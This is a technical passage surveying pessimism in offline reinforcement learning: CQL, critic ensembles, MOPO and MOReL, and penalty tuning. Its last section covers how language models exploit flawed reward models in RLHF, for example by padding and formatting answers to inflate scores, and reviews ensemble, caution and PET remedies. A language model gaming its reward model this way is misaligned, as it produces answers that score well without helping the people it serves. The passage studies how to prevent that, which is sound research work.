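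The shape of the set of plausible models matters too. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, study options whose value is a weighted sum of features. After rescaling the features so that the data are equally informative about each, they compare a ball of plausible weights with a box that limits each weight separately. Apart from logarithmic factors, the box's guarantee is never worse, and it is ten times tighter if the best policy depends on only one of 100 rescaled features.

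*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bound used to choose among a list of policies from another policy's records. The standard estimate reweights the recorded rewards. If the old policy showed a product to 2 percent of visitors and a new one would show it to everyone, each reward from that product counts 50 times. In a record of 100 visitors, a single lucky sale adds 0.5 to the new policy's estimated value.

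Their lower bound comes from an imaginary bettor. For each candidate value ν, the bettor repeatedly bets that the next reweighted reward will be above ν, at odds that would be fair if the policy's true value were ν. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 100 is at most 1 percent. If the bettor would have done so for some ν, that ν is implausibly low and is ruled out. The smallest remaining ν is a 99 percent lower bound. The bettor divides the starting money over all possible betting fractions, so the analyst has no setting to tune.

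The resulting limit on regret scales with the standard deviation of the best policy's reweighted rewards, whereas earlier limits scaled with their root mean square. If those rewards average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, their root mean square is about nine times as large as their standard deviation. Ryu and colleagues report that their method beat all existing methods in their experiments.

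### What the proofs assume

All these results require the environment to stay the same. Jin and colleagues allow the data collector to choose actions in any way, even adversarially, but rewards and next states must follow the same rules during data collection as when the policy is used. If a restaurant's chef leaves, 10,000 old ratings still produce a margin of 0.043, but that margin applies only to the old chef's cooking.

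The proofs also assume that the readings are noisy measurements of the true objective. Suppose one option is worth 0.8 and its readings average 0.8, while another is worth 0.4 but its readings average 0.9 because they measure a flawed proxy. With a million readings of each, both margins are about 0.004, so the pessimist picks the second option almost every time and has a regret of 0.4. More data would make this choice more certain. The penalty covers only the error that comes from noise, so in Buckman and colleagues' terms, the largest overestimate anywhere matters again.

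Finally, the bounds have to be valid for every state and action at once. Jin and colleagues prove that their bounds are valid in linear environments, and in an environment small enough for a table, the penalty can be computed from counts of readings. A learner with too many states for a table has to repeatedly fit a formula or a neural network to backups computed from the previous round's values. Jiang and Xie point out that this process can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter formula that can represent the true value function exactly. Theorists usually address this by assuming that the learner can also represent the backup of every function it can represent. A more flexible formula may violate this assumption more badly, because it adds functions whose backups must also be representable. For large neural networks, researchers have no general way to compute a penalty that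 is guaranteed to be valid, so practical algorithms lower their value estimates by other means.

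## How do offline reinforcement learning algorithms keep their value estimates low?

Practical offline algorithms lower their value estimates indirectly. Some train several networks and use the lowest estimate. Others add a term to the training loss that pushes down the values of actions that aren't in the data. Still others learn a simulator from the data and subtract a penalty from its rewards. Few of these methods have a provable lower bound, and those bounds apply to different quantities.

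### Why the estimates explode

A critic is a network that estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state. An offline algorithm trains it on recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each step it computes a target and moves the critic's estimate toward it:

target = reward + γ × (critic's value of the next action in the next state)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The next state comes from the record, but the next action comes from the policy that the algorithm is training to pick actions with high critic values. If the record has no example of that action in that state, no data correct the critic's value for it.

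Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, describe how the optimizer's curse builds up in value learning. Each target passes an overestimate back to the previous state, whose value is then used in further targets. An offline learner never tries the overrated action, so it never receives the lower-than-expected reward that would correct the estimate.

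Repeated updates can turn a small overestimate into a large one. Suppose a state always leads back to itself, the recorded action gives a reward of 1 each time, and γ is 0.9, so repeating that action forever is worth 10. If the critic's estimate for some unrecorded action is always 10 percent higher than for the recorded one, the target for the recorded action becomes 1 + 0.99 × its current estimate, and the estimate settles at 100. If the gap is 20 percent, the multiplier is 1.08 and the estimate grows without limit. Starting from the correct value of 10, it exceeds 49,000 after 100 rounds.

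Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured overestimation on D4RL, a public collection of records for testing offline algorithms. On three data sets from hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an algorithm that already took the lower of two critics' estimates overestimated its policies' values by 3.7 million, 15 million and 26 trillion. For comparison, a critic that had trained successfully on walker2d, a similar simulated robot, gave values of about 390.

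### The minimum of two critics

TD3, the algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, trains two critics and gives both the same target:

target = reward + γ × min(critic 1, critic 2)

Both critics evaluate the action that the policy picks, but the policy maximizes only critic 1's estimate. The second critic is included because its errors differ from critic 1's, so it may give an ordinary value to an action that critic 1 overestimates.

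In a made-up example of one backup, the recorded reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state offers two actions. Action A appears often in the data and has a true value of 10, and the critics' estimates are 10.2 and 10.0. Action B never appears in the data and has a true value of 6, but the critics' estimates are 14 and 8.

| Rule | Next action | Value used | Target | Correct target for that action |
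|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 alone | B | 14 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| TD3: choose by critic 1, evaluate by the minimum | B | 8 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Choose and evaluate by the minimum | A | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mean minus 2 standard deviations | A | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

TD3 removes most of the overestimate, but its target is still too high because critic 1 chose the action. SAC, the other standard algorithm with two critics, also uses their minimum to choose the action, and here it picks the right one. If the critics had valued B at 14 and 12, all four rules would have chosen B.

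TD3 uses the minimum of two critics in its learning target, but this minimum is not a lower bound on the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues claim only that the target adds no overestimation beyond that of the ordinary target. They accept that the target may be too low, because a policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread those errors. They designed TD3 for learners that can keep acting in their environment, where milder pessimism is enough.

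### Hundreds of critics

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* tested SAC with N critics instead of two, keeping its rule of using the lowest estimate. This algorithm, SAC-N, has no other protection against actions missing from the dataset. A larger N gives a stronger penalty. With 500 critics, the lowest estimate is on average about 3.0 standard deviations below the mean.

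SAC-N needed 10 critics for halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, 20 for most walker2d data sets and 100 for one, and 200 to 500 for hopper. This helps to explain the exploding value estimates that Kumar and colleagues measured on hopper. They also tried 20 critics, far fewer than SAC-N needed there, which reduced the overestimates to between about 2,500 and 885,000.

Hopper needs so many critics because they tend to agree even on unrecorded actions. All of them fit the recorded actions, so they give similar values there. If their values also rise at similar rates in some direction, they give similar values for unrecorded actions in that direction too. Suppose two critics both value a recorded action at 10, and their values rise by 3.0 and 3.1 per unit of change in the action. Half a unit away they give 11.5 and 11.55, so taking the minimum barely lowers the estimate. If the second critic's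 value fell by 3 per unit instead, the estimates would be 11.5 and 8.5, and the minimum would be 8.5.

EDAC, a second algorithm from the same paper, adds a loss that makes the critics' slopes at recorded actions point in different directions. EDAC matched SAC-N using 10 critics on halfcheetah and walker2d and 50 on hopper. Pushing the critics' values apart directly worked badly. On one walker2d data set, the estimates either overflowed or fell far below the true values, because the critics came to disagree about recorded actions as well.

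SAC-N and EDAC approximate a lower confidence bound on each action's value using several networks trained on the same data, but the networks' estimates are not guaranteed to be spread around the true value.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, puts the pessimism into the critic's training. Kumar and colleagues add a term to the usual loss:

loss = ½ × (estimate − target)² + α × (average value of the policy's actions − average value of the recorded actions)

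At each recorded state, the extra term lowers the values of actions that the current policy favors and raises the values of recorded actions. The squared error pulls the recorded actions' values back toward their targets. The strength α plays the role of λ.

If the critic can represent any set of values, the loss is minimized when each action's value equals its target minus α × (p/q − 1), where p is the probability that the policy picks the action and q is the action's share of the recorded actions in that state. Suppose α = 1, the record for a state is 90 percent action A and 10 percent action B, and the policy picks each half the time. The value of A then rises by 0.44 and the value of B falls by 4, which lowers the policy's average value in this state by 1.78.

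Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL gives a lower bound on the policy's average value in each recorded state, provided α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. It can still overestimate individual actions. Leaving out the term that raises the values of recorded actions gives a lower bound for every action, but a looser one. In their hopper tests, the full version underestimated its policies' values by 7 to 43, and the looser version by 23 to 157.

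The proofs cover critics that are tables, linear functions or a restricted class of neural networks, but not deep networks in general. They also assume that the policy changes slowly while the critic learns, so Kumar and colleagues gave the policy a lower learning rate than the critic.

CQL is also mathematically linked to methods that constrain the policy directly. In the exact case, it maximizes the reward estimated from the record minus a penalty for differing from the recorded behavior. In the example, the penalty is 9α for a policy that always picks B and 0.11α for one that always picks A. With α fixed, these penalties don't depend on the number of readings, although in theory a smaller α is enough when there are more data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports results consistent with this interpretation. On walker2d and halfcheetah records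 that mix expert and random behavior, CQL's scores fell as the random share grew.

### Penalties inside a learned simulator

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on simulated experience. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, describe the procedure:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the record to predict the next state and reward.
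2. Start from recorded states and let the policy act in this model for some steps.
3. Replace each reward r with r − λu, where u estimates how wrong the model may be for that state and action.
4. Improve the policy with an ordinary algorithm on the penalized experience.

They prove that every policy's total penalized reward in the model is a lower bound on its total reward in the real environment, provided that u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost reward. Without special knowledge of the environment, the required λ is γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. If that reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, λ is 99. An error of 0.02 in their distance measure then lowers the reward by about 2 per step, which is more than the largest possible reward.

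In practice, MOPO replaces the guaranteed error bound with a heuristic, so the proof no longer applies. The heuristic is the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. That spread includes randomness in the environment, which more data would not reduce. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the original work tried only this measure and that later researchers substituted others.

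MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at about the same time, uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. If the model's uncertainty about a step exceeds a threshold, the simulated run moves to a low-reward absorbing state, which it can never leave. Suppose a risky path gives a reward of 1 per step for 10 steps, but steps 4 and 5 each have an uncertainty of 0.5. A safe path gives 0.6 per step. With λ = 2, MOPO values the risky path at 8 and the safe one at 6, so it chooses the risky path. With a threshold of 0.4, MOReL cuts the risky path off after three rewards and chooses the safe one. Yu and colleagues see MOPO's gradual penalty as an advantage because the policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

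If MOReL's uncertainty test catches every step where the model is badly wrong, its value estimate can exceed the policy's true value by only a limited amount. The estimate can still be too high because MOReL subtracts nothing when uncertainty is below the threshold, so small errors in the model can add up to an overestimate of the policy's total reward.

*Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that a penalty can come with a proven guarantee without a model of the environment. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022) subtract a penalty from every update of a value table, based on how many times the state and action have appeared in the data. For environments with few enough states and actions to list, they prove that a refined version needs close to the smallest possible amount of data when the required accuracy is high.

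### Which part does the work?

D4RL scores run from 0 for random behavior to 100 for an expert policy trained with live trials. D4RL has six data sets for each of its three robots. The table gives results from *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, averaged over four training runs. The medium data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert.

| Method | Hopper, random data | Hopper, medium data | Hopper, expert data | Average of 18 data sets |
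|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3.7 | 54.1 | 107.7 | 49.9 |
| SAC (two critics) | 9.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 16.2 |
| BCQ (policy constraint) | 7.8 | 59.4 | 109.0 | 64.2 |
| MOReL | 38.1 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| CQL | 5.3 | 61.9 | 106.5 | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 31.3 | 100.3 | 110.3 | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 25.3 | 101.6 | 110.1 | 85.2 |

BCQ, a policy constraint method, trains a generator to produce actions like the recorded ones and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Two other policy constraint methods, BEAR and BRAC, had average scores of 52.4 and 54.0. Pessimism improves very little on imitation when the data come from an expert. It helps more on mediocre data, where SAC-N reaches expert level and imitation reaches about half of that.

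The comparison supports pessimism about values, since SAC-N's only protection against overestimation is taking the minimum over its critics. SAC-N and EDAC also chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did, so staying close to the data can't explain their higher scores. But the same team designed SAC-N and EDAC and reran the competing methods. Its runs of CQL scored 61.9 on hopper's medium data, compared with the published 86.6, so a 10-point gap between methods is weak evidence. SAC-N also did badly on a small data set, 5,000 recorded steps of people controlling a robotic hand that turns a pen. It scored 9.5, against 25.8 for imitation and 52.1 for EDAC.

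Policy constraints keep estimates down, but less reliably. In the hopper tests by Kumar and colleagues, BEAR's overestimates were 4, 66 and 1,399, far below those from taking the minimum of two critics. Some of the advantage of model-based methods may come from the model itself, since Yu and colleagues found that an ordinary model-based algorithm with no penalty did much better than SAC on offline data.

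These scores date from 2020 and 2021. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still says that strict policy constraints prevent the learner from finding the best policy, as the 2021 comparison did. Reports on MOPO differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train controllers for real robots and claims safer and more reliable learning. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the expert's behavior is in the data. MOReL had a similar problem in the 2021 tests, scoring 8.4 on expert data from halfcheetah, where imitation scored 91.8.

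### Setting λ without trials

Each value of λ produces a different policy, and choosing among them requires knowing how good each policy is. The algorithm's own value estimates can't be used for this because, as with the portfolio described earlier, they would generally be highest with no penalty.

Held-out data help when there is only one decision to make, as in the online shop example, but sequences of decisions are much harder to evaluate. Jiang and Xie show that the error of the reweighting method described earlier can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose each recorded action was chosen at random from two options, while the new policy always picks the same action in a given situation. After 10 steps, on average only one recorded run in 1,024 matches the new policy at every step. After 20 steps, it is about one in a million.

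The usual alternative is to fit a new critic to each candidate policy. This avoids the exponential growth, but only if the data cover what the policy does and the critic can represent the backups. The new critic also has to estimate the value of the same unrecorded actions that caused errors in training. If the developer then picks the policy with the highest estimated value, that estimate is subject to the optimizer's curse.

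Theory can set the penalty directly when states and actions are few enough to count. The penalty from Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, is

Γ = 2√(V·L/n) + 14·H·L/n

where n is the number of readings, V is the variance of the reward plus the next state's value, H is the number of steps, and L is the logarithm of H × states × actions ÷ the accepted chance of failure. With 10 steps, 1,000 states, 100 actions and a 10 percent chance of failure, L is 16.1. If each step pays at most 1, the total reward is at most 10. The second term alone is larger than that for any action with fewer than about 225 readings, so the algorithm treats such an action as worthless. At 100,000 readings with a variance of 0.25, the whole penalty is only 0.035.

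With neural networks, the algorithm can adjust the penalty during training. For robot control, Kumar and colleagues tune CQL's α automatically, raising it when the estimated value of the policy's actions exceeds that of the recorded actions by more than a target amount. The developer still has to choose the target, and the 2021 comparison used a fixed α for most data sets because that gave the best results.

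Another option is to reuse a setting that worked on similar problems. In EDAC, the setting η controls how strongly the algorithm pushes the critics' slopes apart. With 50 critics on hopper, any η from 0.5 to 2 scored above 94 on five of the six data sets. On the sixth, the random data, η = 0 did best, scoring 25.3 against 6.7 at η = 1. But on the medium data, η = 0 scored 7.3. A developer who doesn't know which kind of data they have could easily pick the wrong η.

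Benchmark researchers can choose settings by testing them in the simulator. For SAC-N, they tried ensembles of up to 1,000 critics on hopper and kept the sizes that worked best. They also stopped training early on the robotic-hand tasks because CQL's performance got worse after about 200,000 steps, a decline that a developer without trials could not see. The published scores therefore show what these methods achieve when each setting can be checked on the real task. A hospital learning a treatment policy from patient records would have to choose λ without that check.

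## Does pessimism stop language models from exploiting their reward models?

Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a second model that imitates human judgment. The scoring model learned from a limited set of comparisons, so the language model is much like an offline learner. Its training favors high-scoring answers, including some that score well only because the scoring model is wrong. In small-scale tests, pessimism about the score has prevented or reduced this problem, though the main test with reinforcement learning also needed a small penalty for departing from the starting model.

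### How the score goes wrong

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons so that it can score any answer. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent. The developer then optimizes the language model, which is the policy, to produce high-scoring answers.

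The simplest optimizer is best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, changes the policy itself through many small updates. Developers who use PPO normally subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × log(answer's probability under the new policy ÷ its probability under the original policy)

The average of this logarithm over the new policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500, so moving the policy further by this method soon takes far more answers.

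In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as optimization moves a policy away from its starting point. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, called the gold model, instead. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose for a while and then fell. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced this overoptimization but didn't eliminate it.

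### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with ensembles. They trained five copies of each proxy on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores in three ways:

- **Mean optimization** uses the average score.
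- **Worst-case optimization**, or WCO, uses the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted optimization**, or UWO, uses the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

The rules can disagree completely. Here are five made-up scores for each of three answers to a prompt, with λ = 0.5 for UWO:

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | WCO | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
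| B | 1.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0, 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| C | 1.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.28 |

The mean picks B because one model rates it very highly. If that model is wrong, an optimizer that uses the mean will exploit the mistake. WCO picks A because a single low score rules out C, which the other four models rate highest apart from the outlier. UWO picks C. WCO has no setting to tune, and it avoids overestimates as long as at least one of the five models doesn't overestimate the answer. None of the rules helps with a shared error, where all five models overrate the same answer.

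UWO subtracts the variance, whereas the lower confidence bounds in the earlier sections subtract the standard deviation. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100, so λ has to be ten times smaller to give the same ranking. A good λ for one reward model may therefore be much too large or too small for another that uses a different scale.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a policy with 1.4 billion. Human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75 percent of the time, so they also ran every test with a quarter of the gold model's labels flipped. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used clean labels.

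With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ensemble rules beat a single reward model in best-of-N, raising the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization even at 12,500 answers per prompt, but the mean did overoptimize with noisy labels. Since the mean also beat a single model, some of the benefit evidently comes from having five models. Pessimism mattered most when the labels were noisy and single models were more likely to make errors that optimization could exploit.

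The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model learns only from differences between scores. Its zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a 75 percent higher score doesn't mean that people would find the answers 75 percent better.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced it and ended with better results than the other methods, but the gold score still declined eventually. With the ensemble, adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong (β = 0.2), which made the final policy much worse. For the main comparison, the researchers picked each method's β by its final gold score, which a developer without a gold model could only estimate by asking people.

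The ensemble's advantage remained across different amounts of training data and reward model sizes. Even when the reward model was about as large as the policy, WCO and UWO improved on a single model. The gains from ensembles and from larger reward models therefore seem to add up, at least at these sizes.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are connected. They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p can simply give each member's score the same weight. They then replace the reward with

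pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E means the average over p.

To derive it, imagine an adversary who may replace p with another distribution Q in order to make the average reward low, but who pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The adversary's total is

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p)

Let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q\* be the distribution that multiplies each probability in p by exp(−r/β) and divides by Z. Writing out KL(Q, Q\*) and rearranging gives

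E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p) = −β log Z + β × KL(Q, Q\*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the adversary minimizes the total by choosing Q = Q\*. The minimum is −β log Z, which is the formula. Q\* keeps all the ensemble's members but gives more weight to those that assign the lowest rewards.

The size of β determines how much the adversary can change:

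- When β is very large, changing the weights is too expensive. The exponential is then nearly 1 − r/β, and the formula gives the mean.
- When β is close to 0, changing the weights costs almost nothing. The lowest score dominates the average, and the formula gives the minimum, as in WCO.
- When r follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²). The formula then gives exactly μ − σ²/2β, which is UWO with λ = 1/(2β).

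UWO therefore assumes that the uncertainty is bell-shaped, and its result can be badly wrong when it isn't. Answer B in the table has a mean of 2.8, a variance of 4.46 and a lowest score of 1.5. The exact formula and the bell-curve version give:

| β | Exact formula | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | −19.5 |

The two values nearly agree when the penalty is mild. With stronger pessimism, the exact value approaches 1.5 but never goes below it, because 1.5 is the lowest score and no weighting the adversary chooses can bring the average below that. The bell-curve version has no lower limit because a bell curve is symmetric. A single score 4.2 points above the mean counts as evidence that the true value could as easily be 4.2 points below the mean, though none of the five models gave a score that low.

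Hahami and colleagues still recommend the bell-curve version as the default for small ensembles. With only a few scores, the exact formula is biased upward because the scores may not include the very bad possibilities. But the estimated variance is also unreliable then. They calculate that with five members, its typical error is about 71 percent of the true variance.

*A Unifying Lens* also suggests avoiding the need to tune λ by setting it from the KL penalty the developer already uses, with λ = 1/(2β). It acknowledges that the two βs could have different values, since one limits how far the policy moves and the other limits how far the adversary can shift the reward. The paper has no experiments. Coste and colleagues used a β of 0.01 with PPO, for which the rule would give a λ of 50, but the λ that worked best in their best-of-N tests was 0.5. The comparison is rough because the optimizers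 are different, but a hundredfold gap is a reason to test the rule before relying on it.

The same approach can also produce optimism. In a Bayesian reading of the RLHF objective, the reward becomes +β log E[exp(r/β)], so uncertainty raises the score. At β = 1, answer B would score 5.41 instead of 1.94. The pessimistic sign comes from assuming an adversary, and the case for it depends on how often optimizers find errors in the reward model.

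All these formulas need a distribution that reflects the reward model's uncertainty, but a standard reward model outputs a single number. Training also usually gives a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference the same label, which makes the model's confidence less reliable. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording how strong each preference is. Their alternative to an ensemble is a Bayesian final layer, which gives a bell-shaped distribution from a single pass through the network.

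### Penalizing unusual answers

Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are practical. Coste and colleagues call them relatively cheap because each member is only a fine-tuned copy of an existing model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider them impractical because good reward models are expensive and organizations typically train only one for each domain. Every member also has to score every answer during optimization.

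They propose a penalty called caution that needs one reward model and one small extra network. It reverses curiosity, a method that rewards a learner for reaching situations its predictions get wrong. The steps are:

1. Draw ordinary answers from the language model to a set of training prompts. Nobody has to label them.
2. Train the small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer.
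3. For a new answer, measure the squared error of that prediction. The error is small for answers like those in the training set and tends to be large for unusual ones.
4. Subtract λ times the error from the reward, and keep the answer with the highest result.

They tested it on best-of-N with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, counting an answer as good only if it was correct. They trained the small network on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The two other test sets were MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at N = 512:

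| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3 percent at its best N, then lost nearly 8 points as N grew to 512. Caution prevented most of that loss. The paper's main reported gain of 15.5 percent compares caution's best result at any N with the reward model's result at 512. The gain is 9.6 points when both methods use N = 512, and 3.3 points when each uses its best N.

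In the last row of the table, choosing the most typical of 512 answers, with no measure of quality, accounts for 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained on GSM8K. On the two harder sets it does better than the combined rule. Yu, Wu and Block say this is because the reward model fails on problems far from its training data, where it favors answers that look like good ones. Using the penalty alone corresponds to a λ so large that the reward no longer matters, which earlier made a lower-bound rule pick the option with the most readings. Choosing the typical answer works when a model's typical answers are better than its unusual ones. Its success is little evidence that the corrected reward is a good lower bound on quality.

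One example suggests that part of the gain may come from format. The reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers to a word problem was long and wrong, and it didn't give its result in the required format. The rule with the penalty ranked that answer 996th. On another problem, the penalized rule's top choice was short, correct and properly formatted, and the reward model had ranked it 976th. A properly formatted answer can still be wrong, but the prompts specified how to present the result, and ordinary answers probably follow such instructions more often than strange ones.

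How well the penalty works depends on both the representation and the predictor. Replacing the reward model's representation with a random network's lowered the GSM8K result with the penalty alone at N = 512 from 79.8 to 72.9 percent. A more powerful predictor predicted the representations more accurately than a smaller one but did worse, because it also learned to predict unusual answers well.

Yu, Wu and Block prove that, in a simplified model, the share of the achievable reward that pessimism misses goes to zero as N grows. The proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right along familiar features but may be wrong along unfamiliar ones, and that unfamiliar features have no effect on true quality. Under these assumptions, penalizing unfamiliarity cannot do harm. The assumption about true quality fails if some answers are unusual because they are better.

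### Teaching the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it against best-of-N. In each round, the current reward model picks its favorite among 64 answers from the starting policy. The training then minimizes

(score of the favorite − score of a reference answer) + w × (error in predicting people's recorded preferences)

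where w is 10 in their tests. The first part lowers the scores of whatever the reward model currently likes best. The second part stops it from lowering scores that the recorded preferences support. Conservative Q-Learning does much the same to a critic. Best-of-N makes the procedure simpler because it finds a high-scoring answer directly, with no need to train a second network to attack the reward model.

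They prove that, with enough comparisons, best-of-N with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as best-of-N with any other reward model whose choices the data cover. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true reward.

The tests used summaries of online posts, written by models of 1 billion parameters. Another language model judged how often each summary beat one written by a person:

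| Answers per prompt | Ordinary reward model | After PET |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

PET did best at every N, but the table doesn't show that it prevents overoptimization. Results with the ordinary reward model were still improving at 128 answers, where PET's lead was smallest. The search may have been too small to make the ordinary model fail.

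PPO on the PET reward, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, beat the human summaries 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. In direct comparisons with six other methods, PET's summaries won between 50.1 and 72 percent of the time. The lead was clearer when the task was to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, where the model that labeled the training data also gave the final grades. PET scored 98.3 there, ordinary PPO 91.8 and the best of the other methods 95.0.

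### Uncertainty as a weight

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide how strongly the policy should learn from each answer. It works with GRPO, which draws a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations it scores above the group's average. A single wrong score can distort the whole group. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief tip, and a useful short answer scores 8 while a padded, heavily formatted one scores 20. The group's average is 9, so the useful answer gets −0.15, the padded one gets +1.66, and the update pushes the policy toward padding.

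Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They hold out part of the data, check how wide the ranges have to be for 90 percent of the real scores to fall inside, and use that setting from then on. This is conformal prediction, and it guarantees the 90 percent rate on average for new cases drawn from the same distribution, without assuming bell curves. The width of the range becomes a noise variance for each answer, and GRPO multiplies the answer's advantage by

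signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance)

If the noise variance is nine times the signal variance, this weight is one tenth.

The expression is the same as the weight in Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment, so the method is closer to shrinkage than to pessimism. It raises an uncertain answer's low score toward the group's average, whereas a lower bound would reduce it further.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method reduces exploitation of the reward model and makes language models better behaved, but their experiments measure only how well the reward model predicts scores for the half of the test answers it is most certain about. On that half, it explained 54.3, 79.4 and 98.5 percent of the variance on three data sets, against 52.7, 77.0 and 95.5 percent for the best of the other methods. They leave tests of reinforcement learning largely to future work.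 They also note that the ranges may become unreliable if the policy moves far from the calibration data. Optimization tends to cause this shift, so the 90 percent guarantee is weakest where the policy is most likely to find errors.

### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a reward model, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable relative to the starting model. The trained policy still implies a reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has made an answer more probable, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO can therefore overoptimize too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the policy's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few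 passes through the data and then fell sharply. Stopping when the error on held-out comparisons was lowest didn't find the best policy, because that error is only loosely related to the quality of the answers the policy writes.

Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the language model on each. An answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any of these versions gives it, after a correction for each prompt. Suppose, leaving the correction aside, that two versions give three possible answers these probabilities:

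| Answer | Version 1 | Version 2 | Lower value | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| Y | 30% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Z | 10% | 40% | 10% | 14% |

Version 2 makes Z four times as likely as version 1 does, and the final policy uses version 1's lower value for Z. The lower values add up to only 70 percent, so they have to be scaled up. A language model has too many possible answers to add up, but PEPO can instead draw an answer from one version and accept it with probability equal to the lower value divided by that version's own value. This takes 1.4 draws on average in the example, and more when the versions disagree more.

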